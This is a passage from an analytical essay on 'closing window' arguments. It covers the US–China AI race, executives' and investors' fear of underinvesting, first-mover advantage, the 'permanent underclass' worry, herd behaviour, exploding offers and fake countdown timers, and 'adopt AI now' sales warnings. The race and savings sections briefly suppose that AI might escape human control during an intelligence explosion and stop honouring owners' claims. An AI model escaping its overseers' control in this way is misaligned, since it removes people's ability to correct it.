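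The United States doesn't always act as if it were in such a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, and it allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If the US government believed that a few months' lead would decide who rules the world, it would be unlikely to let its rival buy the chips it needs to catch up.

Aschenbrenner could still be right that China will race later, since he wrote about what it would do "if and when" it recognized the importance of advanced AI. But if it hasn't started, there is still time to talk, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's reasoning implies that talks have the best chance now, while neither side knows who would win.

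### How long a lead lasts

Most measurements suggest that leads in AI are short. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, according to Abiri. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. That result exaggerates how much China caught up, because the best models were already getting about 90% of the answers right and had little room to pull ahead.

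Measuring a lead in time is more useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that the best openly available models were about three months behind the best models of any kind. It later estimated that Chinese models had been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. This is consistent with Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

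China stayed this close with far fewer resources. The United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri explains that researchers change jobs, companies publish their methods, and repeating the leader's work soon becomes much cheaper. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched one of OpenAI's leading models after a training run that cost about $6 million, although total development cost much more.

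Abiri concludes that countries would accept permanent risks in return for a temporary benefit. But a short lead is also easy to lose, so someone who favours racing can use the same numbers to argue against even a month's delay. The race argument works only if the lead is so fragile today that a little regulation would lose it and so secure later that nobody could ever take it away, which is an odd combination.

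An intelligence explosion could explain the change. In Chan and colleagues' model, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last. Suppose a leader and a rival both follow that path, with the rival six months behind. When the rival starts, the leader's software is about 2.6 times as good as the rival's. Eleven months later, with the rival still six months behind, it is about 43 times as good. If research became harder instead, so that each doubling took longer than the last, the leader's advantage from the same six months would keep shrinking.

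The calculation assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI companies probably won't soon be able to stop a determined government from stealing their models. A rival that steals the leader's latest model makes up most of the six-month gap in a day. It could also sabotage the leader's data centres.

Even a large lead in software may not be enough to dominate a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI improving through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. The leading country would also need to turn its software into weapons, and robots and factories have improved more slowly than software. It would also have to keep control of the AI throughout the intelligence explosion, because if it lost control, no country would win the race.

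The United States was the only country with a decisive weapon, the atomic bomb, from 1945 to 1949. It didn't use those years to conquer the Soviet Union, and Soviet spies helped to end its monopoly. A monopoly on superintelligence might last longer, because the AI could help to defend it, but there is no historical reason to assume that it would.

### The race as an argument against regulation

AI companies can be in a race even if governments are not. They compete for the same customers and researchers, and Anthropic said in its pitch deck that it expected the leaders to become impossible to catch. A company that pauses alone can expect to lose ground to the others.

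But this argument supports a law that makes all of them slow down, because then none of them gains on the rest. To oppose the law as well, a company has to point to a rival that the law can't reach, and China is the obvious candidate. In its 2025 advice on the Action Plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that laws passed by individual US states could weaken national security.

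Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. An executive at Nvidia told senators to balance safety against "preserving the U.S. lead", and the head of another AI company warned them against copying China's regulations. Leach sees a contradiction in the testimony because industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that strict rules would hold it back. The race argument can resolve this, since strict rules in one country might change which country AI comes from even if they can't stop it from coming. This holds only if the rules would slow that country down enough to change the outcome.

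Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of giving up safety rules to win the race. The policy makes sense only if the lead will last, the rules would cause serious delay, and getting there first makes a country safer despite the dangers of rushing. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false. He points out that clear rules can reduce uncertainty for companies and investors.

Some rules do cause delay, and that delay can be compared with the lead. Anthropic's six-week postponement would use up about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months. A two-week safety test would use much less, and a company can often prepare its next model while the test is running. Requiring companies to report how much of their research is automated would cause hardly any delay. The race argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause by one country than against most of the rules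 governments have considered.

China's own rules weaken the claim that regulation loses races. In 2023 its government dropped a plan to license all generative AI services before release, which Abiri takes as evidence that the government also fears falling behind. But it still required companies to undergo security assessments, register algorithms and obey "core socialist values". Chinese companies narrowed the gap while following these rules, though they might have narrowed it faster without them.

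### How the argument can make itself true

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show why racing can look like the only sensible choice. The numbers show how good each outcome is for us:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3 | 0 |
| We race | 4 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because we do better by racing whatever the rival does, and the rival faces the same choice. Both sides therefore race and get a payoff of 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

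Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the table makes racing look too attractive. They lower the value of both countries racing from 2 to 1, because a race raises the risk of war and of losing control of AI, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Even with these changes, any chance that the rival will race is a reason to race. If the rival holds back, we get 3 either way, but if it races, we get 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

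Our influence on the rival could change the answer. If we race, we may convince it that it has to race too. Suppose it is certain to race if we do. Then racing gets us 1, and holding back gets us more than 1 on average as long as the chance that the rival races anyway is below two thirds. The paper warns against taking its numbers literally, but the result shows that the two sides need to argue about how likely the rival is to race even if we hold back. An advocate of racing has to believe that it probably will.

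The table would also change if a race was likely enough to end in extinction. Losing to the rival might then be better than racing, in which case we should hold back even if the rival didn't. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than red. Someone who thinks rule by a rival would be as bad as extinction will accept much more risk than someone who thinks people could eventually recover from such rule.

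A race can also continue without a rival. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany wouldn't. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost everyone else stayed and finished the bomb. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. If Congress created one, its jobs, contracts and budget would give many people reasons to continue even if China turned out not to be racing.

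### The best case for racing

Aschenbrenner's best argument for racing is about safety. He expects that developers may need to pause for about six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure they can control their AI. *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that a country with a two-year lead could pause that long, while a country with a two-month lead would be too frightened to stop. Racing now would therefore allow more caution later, when it matters most.

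Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could do the same job. Any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign would also see how much it could gain by cheating. A small violation might be enough to start an intelligence explosion, and the other side, knowing this, would be tempted to cheat first. This is Fearon's problem of promises that nobody can enforce. Aschenbrenner therefore wants the United States and its allies to win clearly and then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they follow safety rules, roughly as America did with civilian nuclear power.

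If China would race regardless, and would take fewer precautions, an American pause could make everyone less safe. This is a serious argument, and people who oppose racing sometimes answer a cruder version of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that whoever is ahead would give up some of its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They add that China might attack before America finished, and that an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a leading company will sometimes give up time for safety, but it is harder to imagine a government giving up six months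 when its officials believe that each month could decide who controls the world.

A lead also depends on how fast the rival moves, so a country can protect its lead without speeding up. It can make its models harder to steal, which Aschenbrenner and Christiano both want, or sell its rival fewer chips. Better security is useful whether or not China is racing. Chip controls are riskier because they encourage China to make its own chips and may persuade it that a race has begun.

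Another proposal is to threaten sabotage instead of racing. Under "mutually assured AI malfunction", each country would be ready to disable any project that came close to superintelligence, first with cyberattacks and only as a last resort with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could gain time. But a country might attack the wrong data centre, and better algorithms would eventually let developers work without large, easily found data centres.

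Countries can also share methods for keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An American government that expects China to race has even more reason to share such methods, because an AI that escaped Chinese control would endanger Americans too. The government would have to choose carefully which methods to share, since some techniques that make AI more obedient also make it more useful to an army.

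## Investing before the gains are taken

Investors also worry about being late, but the loss they fear is financial. Company executives argue that spending too little on AI is riskier than spending too much. Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, argue that one company will take the market and that they have to own part of that company before it does. Some workers believe they have only a few years to build wealth before AI makes their labour worthless.

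### When executives would rather spend too much

In July 2024, an analyst asked Alphabet, Google's parent company, whether the industry was about to build more data centres than it needed. According to Alphabet's *2024 Q2 earnings transcript* (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai replied that for Alphabet "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He said that Alphabet could use any excess equipment elsewhere in its business, but that failing to be at the front would do much more damage.

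Mark Zuckerberg made the same comparison for Meta in September 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side". He argued that a company that built too slowly could be unprepared if superintelligence arrived within three years. Molla reports in *Zuckerberg* that he also said it was "quite possible" that AI is a bubble.

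Both companies still argued this way in late 2026. Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, said in October, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*). Zuckerberg recalled in an interview that he decided to spend $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the models the money would pay for (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Muse Wonder*). Meta's finance chief had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms" (Witman, 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*). A few days later, Zuckerberg told shareholders, "Our investments are paying off" (quoted in Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

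If one mistake is worse than the other, a company should lean towards the milder one, and a standard calculation shows how far. Suppose each data centre a company needs but lacks costs it three times as much as each one it builds but doesn't need. It should keep building until the chance of needing another falls to 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. If a missing data centre costs nine times as much, the company should keep building until the chance falls to 10%. So the executives' argument justifies building more than a company expects to need, but only up to a point, which neither Pichai nor Zuckerberg specified in those remarks.

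Alphabet is also much closer to it than in 2024. It spent $13 billion on equipment and buildings in the quarter Pichai was discussing, and $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The later figure was 121% of the cash its operations brought in, as calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares during the quarter. Its cloud revenue, however, had grown 82% in a year, according to *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). But the investment bank Jefferies thinks the most likely outcome of the AI boom is a massive destruction of American capital, according to *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning* (Shontell, 2026).

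Pichai's point about reusing equipment applies better to some assets than others. A building or a power connection lasts for decades, while AI chips lose much of their value within years as better ones come out. Reuse also requires another business that needs computers. CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to build data centres and rent them out, has no search engine to run on spare machines, so it could be bankrupted by overbuilding that Alphabet could absorb.

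A company also has a middle option between building everything now and falling behind. It can secure the land and electricity first and order the chips once it knows more about demand. The first step is reversible, but the plan may not work if chips are so scarce that a late order means a long wait.

### Paying for the winner

Anthropic's pitch deck predicted that the leaders of 2025 and 2026 would be impossible to catch, a closing-window argument aimed at investment funds. Funds are receptive to it because a venture fund typically makes most of its profit from a few companies, and its other investments can't make up for missing those.

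But even if the winner does take the whole market, investors can lose money by paying too much. Suppose ten companies are competing, and one will be worth $1 trillion and the rest nothing. If nobody can tell which will win, each is worth $100 billion today. A fund that buys 1% of each company at a $150 billion valuation spends $15 billion in total and ends up with $10 billion. It loses a third of its money even though it was right about the market and owned part of the winner.

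### What moving first has been worth

Lieberman and Montgomery's *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) describes three ways the first company in a market can stay ahead: by learning from experience or patenting what it discovers, by taking scarce resources such as the best locations, and by winning customers who would find it costly to switch. But later companies can copy the leader for less than it spent, wait to see which technology customers want, and adopt a new method while the leader is still tied to its old equipment. So whether moving first pays depends on how easily others can copy the product and what the first company can keep from them.

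*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) used historical records to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. It found that 47% of pioneers had failed, that the average pioneer's market share was 10%, and that pioneers still led in only 11% of the categories. Earlier studies had found that pioneers held about 30% of their markets, but those studies left out companies that had failed and often let managers say whether their own company had been first.

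The companies that led while a market was starting to grow did much better than the pioneers, although they had entered an average of 13 years later. In disposable nappies, for example, Chux was on sale decades before Pampers. Only 8% of these early leaders had failed, and their average market share was 28%.

Golder and Tellis identified the early leaders by their success, so the comparison leaves out companies that entered just as late and failed. It therefore doesn't show that a company should wait 13 years. Their figures for pioneers don't have this problem and are good evidence that being first is seldom enough. They are weaker evidence about today's AI companies, which may be early leaders rather than pioneers, as Google was in search, where several other engines came first.

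### Where AI may be different

AI companies need chips and electricity, which are scarce. If the leaders buy most of the supply, later companies may be unable to get enough at a reasonable price. Opposition to new data centres could strengthen the leaders' advantage, because a company that already has its permits would have data centres that its rivals couldn't build.

A company with many users also sees where its model fails and can use that feedback to improve the next one. Some of this feedback is hard to buy. An assistant that has learned a customer's habits and files is harder to leave, so Lieberman and Montgomery's third advantage may be stronger in AI than in nappies.

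Fast imitation works against all of this. As described earlier, rivals have usually caught up with the best models within months. On the 2024 call where he defended Alphabet's spending, Pichai also said the industry's models were converging on similar basic capabilities. If that continues, a company can't expect to earn much from having the best model for a few months unless it uses that time to win customers who stay.

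Meta is itself a late entrant. It set up a new AI laboratory in 2025 and released Muse Wonder, which Gerut calls its first frontier model, in October 2026. Muse Wonder isn't the best model available, and few companies could afford to spend what Meta did. But Meta got this close to the leaders in the years when, according to Anthropic's deck, they would become too far ahead to catch. An intelligence explosion could still turn a small lead into a huge one, but an investor who relies on that possibility needs evidence for it that ordinary markets can't provide.

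### The permanent underclass

The individual version of the argument became popular in Silicon Valley as a warning that people have only a few years to escape the "permanent underclass". On this view, AI will soon do all paid work, and only people who already own shares, land or machines will have a good income.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing unless something stops it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Most economists thought Piketty was wrong about the past, but Trammell and Patel think his claim may hold in the future.

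In the past, machines needed people to operate them. In a standard model where a third of income goes to the owners of capital, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only 26%. Each machine then earns 37% less, while wages rise by 26%. So when rich people keep saving and investing, they drive down their own returns and raise other people's pay.

If AI and robots can do everything workers do, an owner who doubles the machines also doubles the workforce. Output doubles too, so the return on each machine doesn't fall, and human workers no longer benefit from the added machines. Almost all income goes to owners, and small differences in how people save add up. Suppose one family earns 8% a year on its wealth and reinvests four-fifths of that, while another earns 5% and reinvests a fifth. After 50 years, the first family's fortune is about 22 times its original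 size, and the second's is about 1.6 times.

This reasoning depends on several assumptions:

- Machines can do practically all work more cheaply than people. If some valuable jobs still need a person, wages for those jobs could rise a great deal.
- Nothing else the machines need runs short. If land or energy did, its owners would gain instead, and returns on machines would fall.
- Rich families go on saving and don't spend their fortunes or give them away.
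- Governments protect property and tax it lightly.

Trammell and Patel propose changing the last of these with a steeply progressive global tax on capital. Such a tax would be hard to agree on, but it might still be possible after wages had collapsed. So even if they are right about the mechanism, it doesn't follow that each worker has to get rich in the next few years. That would be true only if people who own nothing when their wages disappear had no later way to get a share, whether through taxes, public payments or gifts.

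Scott Alexander mocks the fear of a permanent underclass in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He says the people who worry about it are mostly well off already and are afraid of missing out on being oligarchs. He expects AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich, with only a "tiny shoreline" of outcomes in between where a few people own everything. Even then, he says, everyone else will be fine, and the worst case is owning a moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth.

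Alexander doesn't argue for his claim that the shoreline is tiny. A world in which most people survive and wealth is very unequal is roughly the one we already have. One person's pledge is also a weak safety net. But if AI makes the world rich enough, a little generosity would do. If output grew a hundredfold, a 1% tax, shared equally, would give everyone about $14,000 a year, roughly today's average output per person. Whether people without capital lived decently would then depend much more on whether anyone collected that tax than on what they had saved in 2026.

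His other argument is more convincing. If the next few years are the last chance to get rich, they are also the last chance to influence what happens, and he thinks spending them making business software to own a slightly bigger moon would be a waste. Someone can accept that the window is closing and still have better uses for the remaining time than making money. Premise 4 is meant to expose this gap in the argument.

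### Whether the savings would still be yours

Shares have value only while someone enforces the owner's claim. When the Bolsheviks cancelled the Russian government's debts in 1918, people who had put their savings into its bonds, many of them in France, lost almost everything.

AI could make such claims harder to enforce. If AI systems escaped human control, they would have no obvious reason to keep paying dividends. If a small group commanded AI soldiers and workers, it would no longer need small shareholders' labour, taxes or consent, and could take their property. If elections still decided who governs, a majority without wages would have good reason to vote for a share of the owners' wealth.

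Saving to escape the underclass therefore works only in a fairly narrow range of futures, where the law is strong enough to protect small shareholders from the powerful but voters can't or won't use it to spread the wealth. This is possible, since property law survived the Industrial Revolution. But a person who gives up a career or borrows heavily to buy AI shares is betting on such a future.

Ordinary saving is easier to defend. Someone who regularly buys a fund that holds shares in thousands of companies will own some capital if wages fall, and can sell it if wages don't fall. This won't make anyone extremely rich, and it may miss some of the largest gains if the fastest-growing companies stay private for years, though Anthropic's planned share sale shows that not all of them do.

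### Why investors with doubts rush in together

Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) explains why professional investors may copy one another even when their own research points the other way. Fund managers want to make money, but they also want to look skilled to their employers. Skilled managers tend to agree because they pick up the same real evidence, while unskilled ones are guessing, so agreeing with others makes a manager look skilled.

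Suppose half of all managers are good. The good ones all see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, and the bad ones in effect toss a coin. One manager has already bought AI shares, and a second has to decide. Employers assume that each manager acts on their own research. Once they know how the shares did, they judge how likely it is that the second manager is a good one:

| | Second manager was right | Second manager was wrong |
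|---|---|---|
| Did the same as the first | 65% | 46% |
| Did the opposite | 53% | 13% |

Being wrong along with someone else does little harm to a manager's rating, because the evidence might have misled two good managers, but being wrong alone does great harm. Suppose the second manager's research suggests that AI shares are too expensive. The first manager's purchase suggests the opposite, so the second thinks the shares are equally likely to rise or fall. The second manager buys, because buying leads to an average rating of about 56% and staying out leads to 33%. An outsider who sees both managers invest in AI therefore learns only the first one's opinion.

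John Maynard Keynes noticed this long before, writing that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". His claim is stronger than the example, in which being right alone still earns a slightly better rating than being wrong with everyone else.

The model fits hired fund managers better than Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's votes and can't easily be fired. He spends because he fears his competitors, who give the same reason. Gerut cites a forecast that technology companies' spending on infrastructure will rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. None of this proves that investors are ignoring their own judgement, since people who all do the same thing are usually responding to the same facts. But if many investors bought in because others had, the number who have done so is much weaker evidence than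 it looks.

### What a late buyer risks

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, reached a record on October 6, 2026. Later that month, Alphabet fell 13% in a day after reporting its results, and Intel fell 29% the next day (Lang and Uberti, 2026, *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*). On November 5, after the Democrats won the midterm elections, investors sold again because they feared that new restrictions would slow the building of data centres. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that an index of chip companies fell as much as 11.2% that day. By then, CoreWeave and Nebius, a similar company, had lost at least half their value since October 6. Xinhua reported another drop on December 4 that left the Nasdaq slightly below its level a month earlier.

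CoreWeave shares fell by at least half between October 6 and November. Anyone who bought at the October 6 price then needed the shares to at least double to break even, which takes more than seven years at 10% a year. A buyer who had borrowed half the money would have had nothing left after selling and repaying the loan. Someone who waited until November could have bought at least twice as many shares for the same amount. An investor's opportunity usually closes because the price rises, and prices can fall again.

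The fall doesn't show that the executives are wrong about AI in the long run. It was partly political and partly caused by higher interest rates, which hurt companies with large debts whatever AI turns out to be worth. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes the analyst Dan Ives, who now expects growth in the technology industry's spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. He still expects the largest companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. Ted Parkhill, who runs an investment firm, told Reuters that AI would certainly transform the world but that this didn't make every AI share worth its price.

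The Nasdaq took until 2015 to get back above its March 2000 peak, and by then the internet had transformed much of business.

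## Deadlines set by the seller

A seller can decide when an offer ends, whereas nobody decides when share prices will rise. Anthropic picked the last day of its December promotion, and a salesman can make an offer that lasts only until the customer leaves the room. AI companies and their advisers also warn of a different kind of deadline, after which anyone who hasn't adopted AI will be left behind.

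### Why sellers want a quick answer

An exploding offer is one that disappears unless the customer accepts it at once. *Search Deterrence* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2013) collects examples, several of them from researchers who infiltrated sales teams. The psychologist Robert Cialdini found a vacuum cleaner company that taught trainees to say they could visit each family only once. The sociologist John Bone found a home improvement firm that gave a "first call discount" to people who signed immediately, and a kitchen company that wanted a £50 deposit to hold its price. Some American judges have offered clerkships that the applicant had to accept before the phone call ended.

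All these tactics make it harder for a shopper to come back after looking elsewhere. Suppose a sofa is worth $30 more to her than its price. A shop across town is equally likely to have a sofa that would leave her $60 better off or nothing she wants, and the trip costs $5. If she can come back for the first sofa, making the trip leaves her $40 better off on average, so she should go. If the offer ends when she leaves, the trip leaves her only $25 better off on average, so she should buy now and gain $30. The deadline means the seller always gets the sale instead of getting it half the time, and she is $10 worse off on average even though she behaves rationally.

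The tactic can also lose sales. A shopper who would gain only $20 from the first sofa should make the trip despite the deadline, and if the second shop disappoints her, she can't come back. Armstrong and Zhou show that exploding offers are profitable when demand falls faster and faster as the price rises. Discounts for buying now, and deposits for the right to buy later, are profitable under much milder conditions because some customers still return.

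A seller may penalise returning customers without announcing a deadline. Someone who comes back has shown that she found nothing better, so the seller can charge her more. If coming back takes effort, she has already made that effort by the time she hears the new price, so the seller can raise it a little further. Customers who foresee this never return, so the result is the same as if the offer had expired when they left.

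Competition may not stop this, because each seller gains by discouraging comparison whatever the other does. When two sellers both do it in Armstrong and Zhou's model, customers pay more for products that suit them less, and the sellers usually earn less too. In their 2016 article, Armstrong and Zhou conclude more cautiously that such tactics often raise prices.

The tactic works only if the seller can tell a new customer from a returning one and the customer can't compare offers before time runs out. Both conditions can hold when a salesman is in someone's kitchen, but neither holds in a supermarket, where a week-long sale leaves plenty of time to visit other shops. Such a sale may still help the shop, for example by attracting bargain hunters or hurrying people who keep putting off a purchase. Anthropic's offer was this milder kind, since subscribers had a week to look at rival products.

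### An experiment with four-second offers

Exploding offers might also work by rushing people into mistakes. *Take it or leave it* (Sugden, Wang and Zizzo, 2019) tested this with 209 people, most of them students. In each task, a participant had ten points to buy an imaginary product and kept whatever they didn't spend. Six prices appeared on a screen one after another. Five were random numbers from 0 to 10. The other was between 0 and 4 and came among the first three. In half the tasks, that offer expired when the next price appeared, 4 or 12 seconds later. The other prices stayed available to the end.

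In one task, a participant had seen prices of 2.27 and 4.09 when an expiring offer of 1.75 appeared. With three prices still to come, someone who waited would pay about 1.61 on average. A person who cared only about the average price would therefore do slightly better by letting the offer go, though few people could work that out in 4 seconds.

The researchers expected people to accept more offers when they had less time, but the opposite happened. When accepting and waiting were equally good on average, participants accepted about 55% of the time with 4 seconds to decide and 69% with 12. A second experiment, with 136 people, gave similar results:

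| Time to decide | Accepted the expiring offer |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 32% |
| 4 seconds | 52% |
| 8 seconds | 55% |
| 12 seconds | 70% |
| 18 seconds | 61% |

The two-second figure is misleading because many participants seem to have run out of time while still deciding. With four seconds, they did surprisingly well. They considered the offer's price and how many more offers were still to come, and they rarely chose a price when a lower one was available.

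Fear of regret didn't explain the results either. Some participants saw the remaining prices after accepting an offer, and others didn't. If people accepted offers to avoid finding out what they had missed, they should have accepted more often when the later prices stayed hidden. In the first experiment they accepted slightly less often, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

People's dislike of even small risks does seem to matter. Participants later chose, with no time limit, between a certain payment and a gamble that matched the choice they had faced earlier. When the two were equally good on average, they took the certain payment 58% of the time. Sugden and colleagues suggest that extra time to think about an expiring offer gives people more time to notice that its price is certain and the alternatives aren't. This is a guess made after seeing the results, but it would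 explain why extra seconds made the offers more attractive.

In a University of East Anglia statement, Sugden describes time-limited offers as "a way of preventing consumers from comparing the firm's offer with other offers". A customer therefore gains little from a few more minutes with the salesman, and more from being able to leave and come back.

A computer made the offers in this experiment, so participants had no reason to suspect a trick. Sugden and colleagues also describe an experiment with human sellers, in which buyers turned down exploding offers more often than they should have. In another experiment, buyers who could punish sellers tended to punish those who had set deadlines.

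### How many countdown clocks are false

Researchers can rarely listen to sales calls, but they can study websites. For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur and colleagues wrote a program that acted like a shopper on about 11,000 English-language shopping sites, adding products to the cart and going on to the checkout. They were looking for dark patterns, which are designs that trick or pressure people into choices they might not otherwise make.

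The researchers found 393 countdown timers on 361 sites. To check whether the deadlines were real, their program revisited the sites every four hours for five days. They called a timer deceptive if it restarted with the same offer, or if it ran out and the offer was still available. By that test, 157 timers (40%) were deceptive. On the fashion site JustFab, for example, customers could still get the deal after a 60-minute timer ran out.

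The true share may be higher, because five days is too short to catch a sale that restarts every Monday. Another 84 sites warned that an offer would end soon without giving a date, so nobody could check those warnings.

Low-stock messages were more common, with 632 on 581 sites, but the researchers could prove only 17 false. Sixteen of those sites reduced the stock number on a fixed schedule and one made it up at random. Eight used ready-made software, including an app called Hurrify. According to Deceptive Design's *Chapter 15*, Hurrify could also produce fake countdown timers and disappeared from the app store of Shopify, an online shop host, some time after a complaint in early 2023.

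### Whether the clocks sell anything

Sellers like countdown clocks, but that is weak evidence that the clocks work. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz tested several manipulative designs on American consumers. Hiding information, asking confusing questions and making it tedious to refuse all got more people to accept a costly service, but messages telling people to act now did not.

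*Examining the Efficacy of Time Scarcity Marketing Promotions in Online Retail* (Hmurovic, Lamberton and Goldsmith, 2023) also found that time limits that help physical shops may not help online. Lamberton told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Why Online Shoppers Aren't Falling for Exploding Deals*, that the team kept changing the product and the size of the discount but couldn't get a countdown clock to increase sales. In one experiment, people received an offer of 30% off pizza. When the offer had a time limit, some wondered whether the ingredients were about to go off or the restaurant had made too much dough.

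Shoppers were less suspicious when the deadline had a cause outside the shop's control, such as a birthday or Christmas. A Christmas deadline did slightly better than an arbitrary one, but only on the last day.

In experiments reported in *Beyond the Shelf*, time limits made people more inclined to look for the same product at other online shops. A salesman in the customer's kitchen can prevent that, but a website can do little to stop it.

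Reviews that combine many studies have found mixed results on time limits. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effects of Product Scarcity*, by Ladeira, Lim and colleagues, found that limited time and limited quantity didn't make people more likely to buy. *Scarcity tactics in marketing* (2022), which combined 416 results from 131 studies, found that time limits work best for purchases that buyers care about and consider carefully. Business software is probably one of those purchases. However, the 2022 review measured what people intended to buy rather than what they bought.

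Pressure can increase sales, at least when it comes from low stock. According to *Disclosing Product Availability in Online Retail*, hourly sales rose 13.6% when a retailer told customers that a product was genuinely running out. The return rate also rose, by 17.0%, and sales after returns were up 12.5%. *The Effects of Pressure and Self-Assurance Nudges on Product Purchases and Returns* (Ghose, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment in a real online shop. After subtracting returns, helping customers feel sure of their choice sold as much as pressure from scarcity or from other shoppers. A shop that ignores returns will therefore overestimate how much pressure increases its sales.

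### What the law forbids

Under the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, it is always illegal to seek an immediate decision from consumers by falsely telling them that a product, or a particular deal on it, will be available only for a very limited time. A timer that restarts with the same discount is a clear example.

The UK has the same ban in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without first going to court. In 2024, before the regulator had that power, the discount site Wowcher promised the regulator that it would change how it used countdown timers.

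The United States has no equivalent list in federal law. The Federal Trade Commission relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, so it has to show that a particular claim was likely to mislead customers about something important to them. In its pricing guides, though, it tells sellers not to make a "limited" offer that isn't limited. Lechevalier (2024) reviews European and US law on dark patterns and identifies gaps.

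A ban on false deadlines doesn't cover a salesman who says an offer ends tonight and then withdraws it, even though he has stopped the customer from comparing prices. In Armstrong and Zhou's model, this kind of honest deadline harms buyers.

The law helps even less against a warning that a company will fall behind if it doesn't buy AI. The EU and UK lists protect consumers, not businesses. The warning is also much harder to prove false than a claim about when an offer ends, because it is a forecast about competitors.

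### "Adopt now or be left behind"

Matt Shumer, the chief executive of OthersideAI, which sells AI writing tools, published a widely read version of this warning in February 2026. He advised people to start using AI at once and said "most people won't hear it until it's too late" (quoted in Piper 2026, *Can you tinker your way out of the permanent underclass?*). Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, told his staff they were committing "career suicide" if they weren't experimenting aggressively with AI.

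Shumer's essay, *Something Big Is Happening*, also explains why the opportunity would end. He thought that people who used AI well would stand out while most of their colleagues ignored it, and that this advantage would disappear once everyone caught on. If so, a person who starts late misses a temporary advantage and then catches up with everyone else, which is a reason to start early but doesn't explain how anyone could be too late.

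*The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from the NANDA project at MIT, made a similar argument to companies. It became famous for finding that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. It also warned that time was running out to join the other 5%, because companies were committing to AI systems that learn from their data and become hard to replace. NANDA develops technology for connecting AI agents, so it has an interest in companies adopting agents.

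Such warnings seem to influence people who control large budgets. IBM, which sells AI software and consulting, surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 2025, and 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. The executives surveyed also reported that only about a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return.

The warnings also avoid the weakness of the countdown clock. Shoppers distrusted deadlines that the shop had made up and were more willing to accept one set by Christmas. These warnings base the deadline on what competitors are doing, so the vendor seems to be reporting it rather than setting it. The claim about competitors may be true, but it needs more evidence than a holiday's date does.

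### What could close the window for a buyer

Adopting AI late could be a real disadvantage, partly because people get better at using it with practice and companies need time to reorganise around it. But Piper argues that AI tools change so fast that any advantage to being early "vanishes as fast as it accrues".

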